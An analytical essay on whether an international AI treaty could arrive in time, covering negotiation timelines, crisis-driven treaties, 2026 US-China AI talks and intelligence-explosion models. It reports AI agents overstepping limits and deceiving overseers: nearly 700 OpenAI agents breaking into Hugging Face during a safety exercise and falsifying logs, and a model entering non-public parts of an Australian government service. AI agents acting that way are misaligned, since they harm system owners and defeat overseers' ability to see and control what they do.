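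The follow-up's best guess was at least a 40% chance of enough time to implement the agreement. That estimate depended on a review of forecasts whose median date for transformative AI was 2045, with a tenth percentile of 2025 and a ninetieth percentile after 2070. The report expressed scepticism about short timelines and leaned towards the middle of that range.

The follow-up's own estimates show how much depends on when transformative AI arrives. If a risk awareness moment comes in 2026, negotiation takes four years and enforcement takes another year to set up, the agreement is working in 2031. If economic dependence closes the window two years before transformative AI, the agreement is in time only if transformative AI arrives in 2033 or later. There are 12 years to spare if it arrives in 2045, but the agreement is three years late if it arrives in 2030. Someone who expects transformative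 AI by 2030 can therefore accept nearly everything in the follow-up and still conclude that a treaty is futile.

It isn't clear that the risk awareness moment has happened, either. By late 2026, many people at the leading developers wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, and the US and China had begun to talk about dangerous AI. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president seriously considering extreme measures would be unlikely to say that. If the governments that would have to sign are not yet alarmed, Guest's four years have not started, and AI development continues in the meantime.

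### Bargains that go stale

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives another reason to expect negotiations to fail. In March 2025, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argued that talks on AI can drag on because the bargain loses its value. Even if someone drafted a treaty tomorrow that suited every government's present interests, governments would repeatedly "wake up" to what AI can do over the months and years of negotiation. Each time, they would change their minds about which risks are real and which benefits they can't miss out on. Talks that began with deepfakes, copyright and jobs might end with misuse and strategic power, and by then the early compromises would be worth little.

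Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal subject and nearly failed once AI became politically important. He describes three connected changes. Governments began to see AI as a matter of economic policy, with some implications for security, rather than consumer market regulation. AI also became important enough to affect elections. As a result, decisions moved from technical advisers in ministries to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust compromises that others had reached with different priorities.

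A simple model, using illustrative assumptions that are not Leicht's, shows how badly this could affect a long negotiation. Suppose governments change their minds once every two years on average, at random times, and each change restarts the talks. An agreement that needs four undisturbed years then has only a 14% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, and states would take nearly 13 years on average to complete it. One that needs three months has an 88% chance at the first attempt and takes barely more than three months on average. Under these assumptions, simplifying an agreement saves far more time than the reduction in negotiating work alone.

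Real negotiations rarely restart from the beginning, and the AI Act did eventually pass. Talks also can't keep moving to higher levels of government, because once presidents are negotiating, nobody above them can reopen the deal. Some changes of mind make agreement easier, since a government that has grown more afraid of losing control of AI will be more willing to sign. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest against talks that begin before governments are alarmed, which is when people who think a treaty is urgent want them to begin. After a risk awareness moment, the main danger is that a government decides AI will settle the military balance and would rather compete to win than limit AI.

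Treaty designers can protect a bargain against some of these changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States could adopt some measures immediately and adapt the structure as research advances. This ability to adapt would keep the rules up to date, but it couldn't keep a government in a bargain it no longer wanted.

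Leicht also doubts that the main powers want an agreement. The United States can regulate its own developers and needs little from other countries on AI. Inspections could expose model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods, which both great powers increasingly guard as strategic assets. If he is right, Guest's estimate of a 40% chance of serious negotiations is too high, although Guest assumed a level of alarm that didn't exist when Leicht was writing.

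### Reactive agreements

Leicht distinguishes between preventive international agreements on AI ("a priori" governance), which states make before anyone develops and deploys powerful AI, and reactive ones ("a posteriori" governance), which they make in response to something AI has already done. He thinks reactive agreements are much more likely, but he doesn't conclude that international agreements are pointless.

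He can imagine several triggers. AI might help someone create a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack that threatens whole countries. Powerful systems might spread to rogue actors, or economic disruption might drive mass migration. An arms race might also become too expensive for the leading states, which he thinks is what led to the Washington Naval Treaty, an example MIRI also cites. The naval race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Chatham House (2026) similarly expects that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, as happened with nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster.

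Leicht expects many small agreements of this kind and no single large one. He thinks the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme is a closer model for them. It addressed one risk from one country, won the support of China and Russia as well as the United States, and mostly secured Iran's compliance. It also collapsed, which he takes as a reason to prepare reactive agreements well. He worries that leaders would write them at late-night summits, with hastily assembled advisers and amid strong public anger. He compares this with the Treaty of Versailles, where political pressure to punish Germany overrode expert advice.

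A narrow agreement takes less time to negotiate, and the triggering event gives states a reason to act. But they start responding only after that event, so the approach depends on AI doing serious but survivable harm well before the point of no return. In a fast takeoff, that harm might come only weeks before it. One of Leicht's triggers is the spread of superintelligence to rogue actors, which assumes that its first owners have kept it under control. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence could end human control can't rely on an agreement that states make after it exists.

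### Deals without a treaty

States don't always need a treaty, and this is the best reply to the claim that a working agreement takes several years. An American president can make an executive agreement without the Senate vote that a treaty requires, and leaders can simply announce a joint commitment.

The 2026 talks between the United States and China show how quickly negotiations can move. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also agreed to start a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that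 month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

This is close to the narrow bargaining between leaders that Leicht predicted, and it happened within months of the attack on Hugging Face. But these commitments require very little of either country, and none limits how powerful an AI system either may train. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Shenzhen meeting ended with promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington had moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology.

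Even an incident channel needs rules to be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could allow.

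Guest's estimate of four years already includes some of the time that informality would save, because he thought it at least 40% likely that his agreement would start as something less formal than a treaty. Subtracting the full saving from his estimate would count part of it twice. For a limit on training, the slow part is likely to be settling what inspectors may see, and governments have to do that whether or not the agreement is a treaty.

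### Compliance before ratification

States can also start following an agreement before it legally binds them, which shortens the enforcement stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but entered into force only in April 1997. If AI developers carried on as before during a gap that long, a three- or four-year window would close. Guest expected much less delay because frightened governments would want the limits in place quickly. He thought governments might start following the limits almost immediately after signing, or even during the negotiations as a sign of good faith.

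Verification can start early as well. States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and set up a commission that year to prepare its monitoring, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The 2023 follow-up report estimated that oversight of AI training would take 6 to 12 months to become fully operational after an agreement, or perhaps one to three months with preparation and help from industry. It called these estimates rough, and the 9.4-year average for nuclear safeguards is a reason to treat them as optimistic.

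Early compliance works best where other countries can see it, for instance when a government stops building a giant data centre. A promise to stop research on better algorithms is much less convincing. Early compliance with a complete halt might therefore save the months that ratification takes, but states would still need working inspections to trust the halt for long.

### A pause to lengthen the window

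Governments could also lengthen the response window by slowing AI development while they negotiate, a possibility the futility argument leaves out. On Guest's figures, an extra year helps most when the window is already around three years, raising the chance that serious negotiations finish in time from 25% to 50%. Going from one year to two raises the chance only from almost nothing to 5%, and going from seven to eight adds about four percentage points.

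A pause between rivals is itself an international agreement, so if it needs the same inspections as the treaty, it can't come much sooner. The United States could pause alone first, but that would gain only about as much time as its lead over China. A six-month lead would extend a three-year window to three and a half years and raise the chance to 38%.

A pause must also delay the danger by more than it delays governments' alarm about it, a point Guest made about any attempt to slow AI. If officials become worried mainly by seeing what new models can do, a pause on new models may also postpone the risk awareness moment. A pause that begins after governments are alarmed avoids this problem.

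Opponents argue that a pause could make the later stages of AI development more dangerous. *AI pause will likely backfire* claims that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, which leave people less time to study an AI system, correct it and intervene. On this view, a pause is harmful to the extent that it makes sudden jumps in capability more likely. This could happen if chips pile up while training stops and developers use them all when it resumes.

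In 2026, Leicht made a broader case against pausing in *Press Play To Continue*, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes much of his essay, lists his reasons for thinking that AI development is going fairly well: there are few spare chips for a new method to exploit, several developers share the lead, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. He fears that development after a pause would start from a worse position, and he thinks a pause is unlikely to win over centrist politicians.

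The danger from spare chips depends on what governments pause. If they stop large training runs but let companies keep building data centres, each year of delay adds to the computing power available when training resumes. A ban on new data centres would slow that build-up, although chipmakers could still stockpile chips and researchers could still find better algorithms. The net delay is what matters for a treaty. If governments pause for a year, but development then takes eight months less to reach the point of no return than it would have without the pause, negotiators gain only four months.

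## How fast states have reached agreements after crises

Guest's four-year estimate is based mostly on negotiations that began without an emergency. Governments have reached agreements much faster after some disasters. Many people who want an AI treaty therefore expect one to follow a "warning shot", an event short of global catastrophe that makes extreme AI risk credible to governments.

The table shows how many days passed between each crisis and the agreements that people usually credit to it. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, the count starts on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles. For COVID-19, it starts on 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

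| Crisis | Agreement | Days to signature | Days to entry into force | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum, 20 June 1963 | 235 | 235 | Washington and Moscow keep a direct communications link. |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 281 | 347 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water. |
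| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 28 March 1979 | No treaty | – | – | – |
| Ozone hole reported, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 853 | 1,326 | Richer states freeze and then halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Early notification convention, 26 September 1986 | 153 | 184 | States warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. |
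| Chernobyl reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Assistance convention, 26 September 1986 | 153 | 306 | States cooperate on emergency help. |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 11 March 2011 | No treaty, only a voluntary action plan | – | – | – |
| Sarin attack in Ghouta, Syria, 21 August 2013 | Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, 14 September 2013 | 24 | 54 | Syria declares and destroys its chemical weapons. |
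| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, adopted 20 May 2025 | 1,937 to adoption | Needs an annex and 60 ratifications | States prepare for pandemics and share samples, vaccines and drugs. |

### What the fast agreements cost

The two Chernobyl conventions are the best evidence that states frightened by a disaster can make binding law in months. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, so states clearly needed a rule requiring them to report accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on notifying neighbours in 1985. Government experts used these to draft the two treaties in about four weeks in the summer of 1986.

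States agreed to a duty to warn five months after the accident, but neither convention set rules for running a reactor. They adopted a treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, only in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. Even then, they accepted general principles and regular review by other members, not detailed technical standards.

The hotline also required few concessions. During the missile crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and a direct link fixed this without limiting either side's weapons.

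The test ban did restrict something both superpowers valued, but negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958. They had been stuck on how many inspections to allow for underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the text in ten days. Each side could use its own instruments to detect the kinds of test the treaty banned. Both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

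Syria gave up the most in the shortest time. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avoid them. Syria joined a treaty that had been in force since 1997 and had permanent inspectors ready to send. The chemicals Syria declared had left the country by June 2014. But its declaration was incomplete, and international inspectors later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. No one can coerce the United States or China in this way.

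Five of these agreements came within a year of the crisis, and three of them required very little of their parties. The other two were a test ban that had been under discussion for years and an existing treaty that Syria joined under threat of attack. None of the five is a case of governments freely accepting a demanding limit within a year without earlier work on it. A halt to large AI training runs would be that kind of limit, unlike an incident hotline.

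The fast agreements also shared some practical features. Somebody had already done much of the drafting, or a suitable treaty already existed. Either very few governments had to consent, as with the hotline, or no government lost much by consenting. None of the agreements had to wait for a new inspection system.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals imposed real costs, and it took over two years to reach. The treaty worked by starting with modest limits and tightening them later. States first agreed to halve their use of the chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

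Governments can also accept costly limits without a treaty. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, banking regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to get more of their funding from shareholders. The rules have no legal force until each country adopts them, and the regulators had been meeting in the same committee since 1974. They still took 27 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to publish the rules.

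### Five conditions for an agreement

A comparison of famous crises suggests five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to an international agreement:

- **Existing institutions.** A trusted body can bring hostile governments together and has the experts to draft a text. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so it didn't have to accept a conference called by its rivals.
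- **Clear attribution.** Governments agree on what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries, so that each has a stake in what the others do.
- **Political alignment.** The states that matter see an agreement as in their interest, or at least not as a gift to a competitor.
- **Ready solutions.** Somebody has worked out a response that governments can adopt quickly.

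These are rough judgements of how the conditions apply to five of the crises:

| Crisis | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Ready solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little interest in a treaty | Partly |
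| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Partly |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Three Mile Island released little radiation, and all the serious consequences were in the United States. American regulators could correct the faults in training and emergency planning themselves. Other countries studied the accident and changed their own procedures, but it revealed no problem that required a treaty.

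Fukushima did not lead states to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety, even though the accident was rated as severe as Chernobyl on the international scale. It did little harm outside Japan, and states already had a duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required states to design new plants to limit radioactive releases and to upgrade existing plants for the same purpose. The United States and others objected, and in February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force. The amendment failed because it would have been expensive for governments, although an institution was in place, the cause of the accident was known and the text had been drafted.

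COVID-19 harmed nearly every country, and the WHO already existed, but governments disputed where the virus came from, and the United States and China blamed each other. States agreed to draft a treaty only in December 2021. The World Health Assembly adopted the text in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. The Assembly left the hardest question, how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and who would get the resulting vaccines, to an annex that states had to agree on before they could sign the treaty.

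The five conditions fit these failures, but this is weaker support than it looks because the conditions were derived from the same few cases. "Political alignment" also nearly restates the result, since we infer whether states' interests were aligned from whether they signed. The condition can help predict agreements only if someone can assess it beforehand.

Clear attribution of a crisis to its cause seems less necessary than the other conditions. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. But they were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The flights that gathered the decisive evidence took place in August and September 1987. Governments acted on a plausible theory because cheap substitutes for CFCs were coming and the largest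 producer, DuPont, had stopped opposing regulation.

The two reactor accidents that did not lead to treaties suggest a sixth condition, which is that the crisis must expose a gap only an international rule can fill. Chernobyl did, because no binding worldwide rule required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. If the obvious remedy for an AI accident were better security at one company, the accident would probably lead to national regulation first.

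### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in the 1980s why governments suddenly act on problems they have long ignored. He described three streams that usually run separately: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and politics changes through elections, public mood or pressure from organised groups. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly. People with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", then try to present it as a solution to the problem getting attention.

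Three Mile Island fits Kingdon's account well. The accident produced no treaty, but it opened a policy window inside the United States. A presidential commission recommended reforms, and the nuclear industry founded its own inspection body in December 1979. After Chernobyl, plant operators around the world copied that body's methods through an international association.

Nobody had a finished treaty to offer in the spring of 2020, when public attention to COVID-19 was greatest. Negotiations started almost two years later and ended after several governments had lost interest. They still produced a text, so fading attention doesn't always prevent an agreement. But it can delay the agreement, reduce the number of parties and leave difficult questions for later.

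Kingdon based his theory on American health and transport policy, where one government decides. An AI treaty needs policy windows to be open in the United States and China at the same time. If each government were open to a deal for six months in every two years, at unrelated times, both would be open to one only about a sixteenth of the time. A shared shock helps mainly by opening both windows at once.

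The case for preparing before a crisis rests on the same reasoning. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis might overcome the deadlock between the United States and China because it speeds up decisions and weakens the people who can veto them. They studied the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. Two of the factors they found are not among the five conditions: leaders have to present the event as a shared crisis, not an isolated failure, and somebody needs recognised authority to decide quickly.

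They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaty texts in separable parts, with agreed red lines, and to give national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. They also recommend diplomatic back-channels and technical means of shutting down a model. The IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 show why drafting texts early is sensible. It is less clear that preparation would have saved the Swiss amendment, since governments already had the proposal before them when they rejected it. Drafting in advance saves time, but it doesn't reduce what governments give up by accepting a limit.

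### The crises nobody cites

A treaty makes the crisis behind it more famous, so a list of famous crises exaggerates how often treaties follow. A fairer method is to choose events by their severity and then check whether a treaty followed. Of the seven nuclear accidents usually rated 5 or higher on the seven-point international scale, only Chernobyl quickly led to a treaty. The other six were Chalk River in 1952, Kyshtym and Windscale in 1957, Three Mile Island, Goiânia in 1987 and Fukushima.

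One in seven is about 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The Soviet government also kept Kyshtym secret for decades, so that accident could hardly have prompted negotiations. Still, the nuclear record supports the claim that serious accidents sometimes lead to treaties, but not the claim that they generally do so within months.

The choice of starting date can also make an agreement look faster than it was. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs in 1974. Governments had signed a framework convention on ozone two months before the ozone hole became public, and had already planned to negotiate a protocol by 1987. The test ban came 281 days after the missile crisis, but more than nine years after the American test in March 1954 that dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and led to worldwide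 demands for a ban. In both cases the crisis probably strengthened or completed an effort already in progress.

States have sometimes reached agreements without a disaster first, though these cases also get less attention. They agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica in 1959 and weapons of mass destruction out of orbit in 1967. Wilkinson and colleagues write that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone, but these limits were easier to accept because few governments had anything to give up in either place. This favours early limits on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

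### The Hugging Face break-in and the US-China talks

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first AI incident to come shortly before an agreement between governments. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026.

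| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | In Beijing, Bessent announces that the two countries will begin talks on AI. | 60 before |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | 0 |
| 24 September | China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue on AI has taken place. | 73 |
| 25 September | The White House announces a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. | 74 |
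| 10 November | Bessent sets out what he expects from the talks. | 120 |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. | 129 |

Seventy-four days is less than half the time between Chernobyl and its two conventions, but the conventions that governments signed in 1986 were detailed treaties that created legal duties. In September 2026 the United States and China announced only that they would set up an AI communication channel. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains one sentence about the channel.

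The two governments used different names for the talks. The United States called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on which systems its terms covered.

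### Whether the incident caused the deal

The talks were under way before the break-in. Bessent announced on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He said that discussions were possible because the United States was ahead. Before the May summit, a White House official had also spoken of opening a conversation about AI, and said it was still undecided how formal any resulting channel would be (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026).

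Tech Times attributes AI's place on that agenda largely to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic declined to release it publicly. The May talks were not the first, since American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said the Chinese side showed little interest in shared risks and wanted above all to catch up.

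The break-in may still have changed the content of the deal. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. By late September, he was proposing that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The break-in was an accident involving agents that nobody had told to attack, which is a much better argument for notification than for keeping models away from terrorists. But this is an inference from timing, since the announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face, and the date of the September summit largely determined when any agreement would appear.

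The incident most likely strengthened the case for one item in talks that would have happened anyway. The ozone hole and the missile crisis probably had a similar effect on the agreements that followed them. These cases are some evidence that warning shots lead to agreements faster when diplomats are already meeting, but very little evidence that a warning shot can start serious negotiations by itself.

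Based on the five conditions, one would have expected a modest result. Attribution was unusually clear because OpenAI identified the agents as its own. A hotline was a ready solution, since the Cold War hotline could serve as a model. But no international body for AI has the IAEA's standing with both governments, and the harm fell mainly on one company. Political support was mixed at best. Roytburg reports that on the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

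### What Shenzhen added

In his November speech, Bessent had listed model testing and keeping human judgement in command of AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the planned dialogue listed neither subject.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. His tone had changed since he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

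The other result was an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, so the public version is Bessent's description on television. AsiaOne quotes him saying both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow an AI system to choose many smaller targets without human approval.

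In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less firmly recorded. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

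Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. That is about five months after the break-in, which is how long states took to sign two conventions after Chernobyl.

### What the incident channel still lacks

By late November the governments had left most of the channel's working rules unsettled in public:

- **Threshold.** They had not said what kind of incident requires an alert, or whether an alert is a duty or a courtesy.
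- **Staffing.** They had not named the offices that would send and receive alerts. Triolo told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes.
- **Response.** They had not said what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without a shared understanding of this, one country could mistake an accident for an attack.
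- **Secrecy.** They had not explained how a government could describe an incident without revealing how its companies' models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting such information.

The threshold matters most, because experts suggest different ones, and the same event could meet one but not another. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face break-in would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, Washington might have had nothing to report in July.

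A two-country channel would not cover some incidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The harm was small, but it crossed a border, and Australia isn't a party to the arrangement.

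Notification also depends on somebody knowing what happened. Sweden could detect the radioactive fallout from Chernobyl without Moscow's cooperation. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. For the first week, even an honest American official with a working hotline could not have told Beijing whose agents they were.

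## Whether a fast takeoff would leave time to respond

The week OpenAI took to identify its own agents as the attackers would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but it would use up more than a tenth of a two-month one. Governments that plan to wait for a warning and then negotiate need a clear warning to come before the point of no return. They also need to recognise it and have enough time left to reach an agreement and enforce it. They could spend a year arguing about a clear warning, and even if they recognised it at once, they might have only a month left to act.

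In 2014, Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast, and described what political institutions could do in each. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, states that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. They could try several approaches, and better solutions would make most of their earlier preparations obsolete. A moderate takeoff of months or years would leave too little time to build new institutions, so governments would have to use the ones they had. In a fast takeoff of minutes to days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, and only very simple or pre-planned actions would be possible.

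Most current estimates fall in Bostrom's moderate range, which is too wide to help a diplomat much. It includes both two-month and five-year takeoffs, and many arms treaties took less than five years to negotiate.

### The three feedback loops

Many people who build AI think it could speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They write that many in the field expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because it could automate AI research.

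In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code behind the next model. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots expand the factories that make the chips.

The software loop could run fastest because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. Better chips usually take years because companies have to manufacture them and may need to build a plant first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software alone. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

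They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

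These AI researchers could all run in existing data centres, so a treaty that checked only for new construction would miss a software explosion.

### What could slow the software loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run AI workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used most of the rest. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce explosive AI progress. They might be enough if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is too thin to settle this.

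Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Data could be another limit. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

A large training run can last three months or more, so a two-month takeoff couldn't include even one run of that length. Developers would have to keep improving the same model after its main training, or find ways to train much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how the time needed for each round of improvement limits explosive growth. Ord still thinks repeated rounds could speed up AI relative to safety research and society's ability to respond, since neither would necessarily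 speed up too.

### How long a takeoff might last

Chan and colleagues use a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, while progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

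Their figures come from a study of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, each doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the next doublings would take 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

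We can use the same figures to work out when the acceleration would become noticeable:

| Months after AI takes over all AI research | Speed of software progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | Same |
| 9 | 2 times |
| 12 to 13 | 3 times |
| 15 | 5 times |
| 17 | 10 times |

More than half the time it takes to reach a tenfold pace passes before progress is twice as fast. A government that waited for the doubling would have less than eight months left before the tenfold pace, and would lose some of that time confirming that the doubling was real.

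In 17 months, software would improve about as much as it would in three years at today's pace. Nobody knows whether that is enough to reach superintelligence, so the figure is not a forecast of the time to superintelligence. The result also changes a lot with *r*. With the paper's other main parameter fixed, an *r* of 1.2 gives about 27 months and an *r* of 1.9 gives about 11. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion.

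Other assumptions could make the model's estimate too fast or too slow. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which would slow progress. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may overstate what software can do alone. But the model assumes that progress starts at today's pace, even with millions of AI researchers at work. If those researchers immediately made progress eight times faster, the same doublings would take about two months.

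In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. They considered how much full automation would speed up research at first, how quickly returns would diminish, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

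Eli Lifland's forecast for the AI Futures Project starts earlier, at the automated coder, and gives a 40% chance that reaching superintelligence from there takes more than three years. In the project's median run, each doubling also took longer than the last, whereas in the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, each one takes less time. The two models measure doublings differently, but their results still differ on whether the loop would speed up without more computing power.

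These estimates make a takeoff of one to several years more plausible than one of two months, if the loop can sustain itself. They are less informative about when a takeoff would start. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In METR's simpler model, AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032.

### Whether the loop has begun

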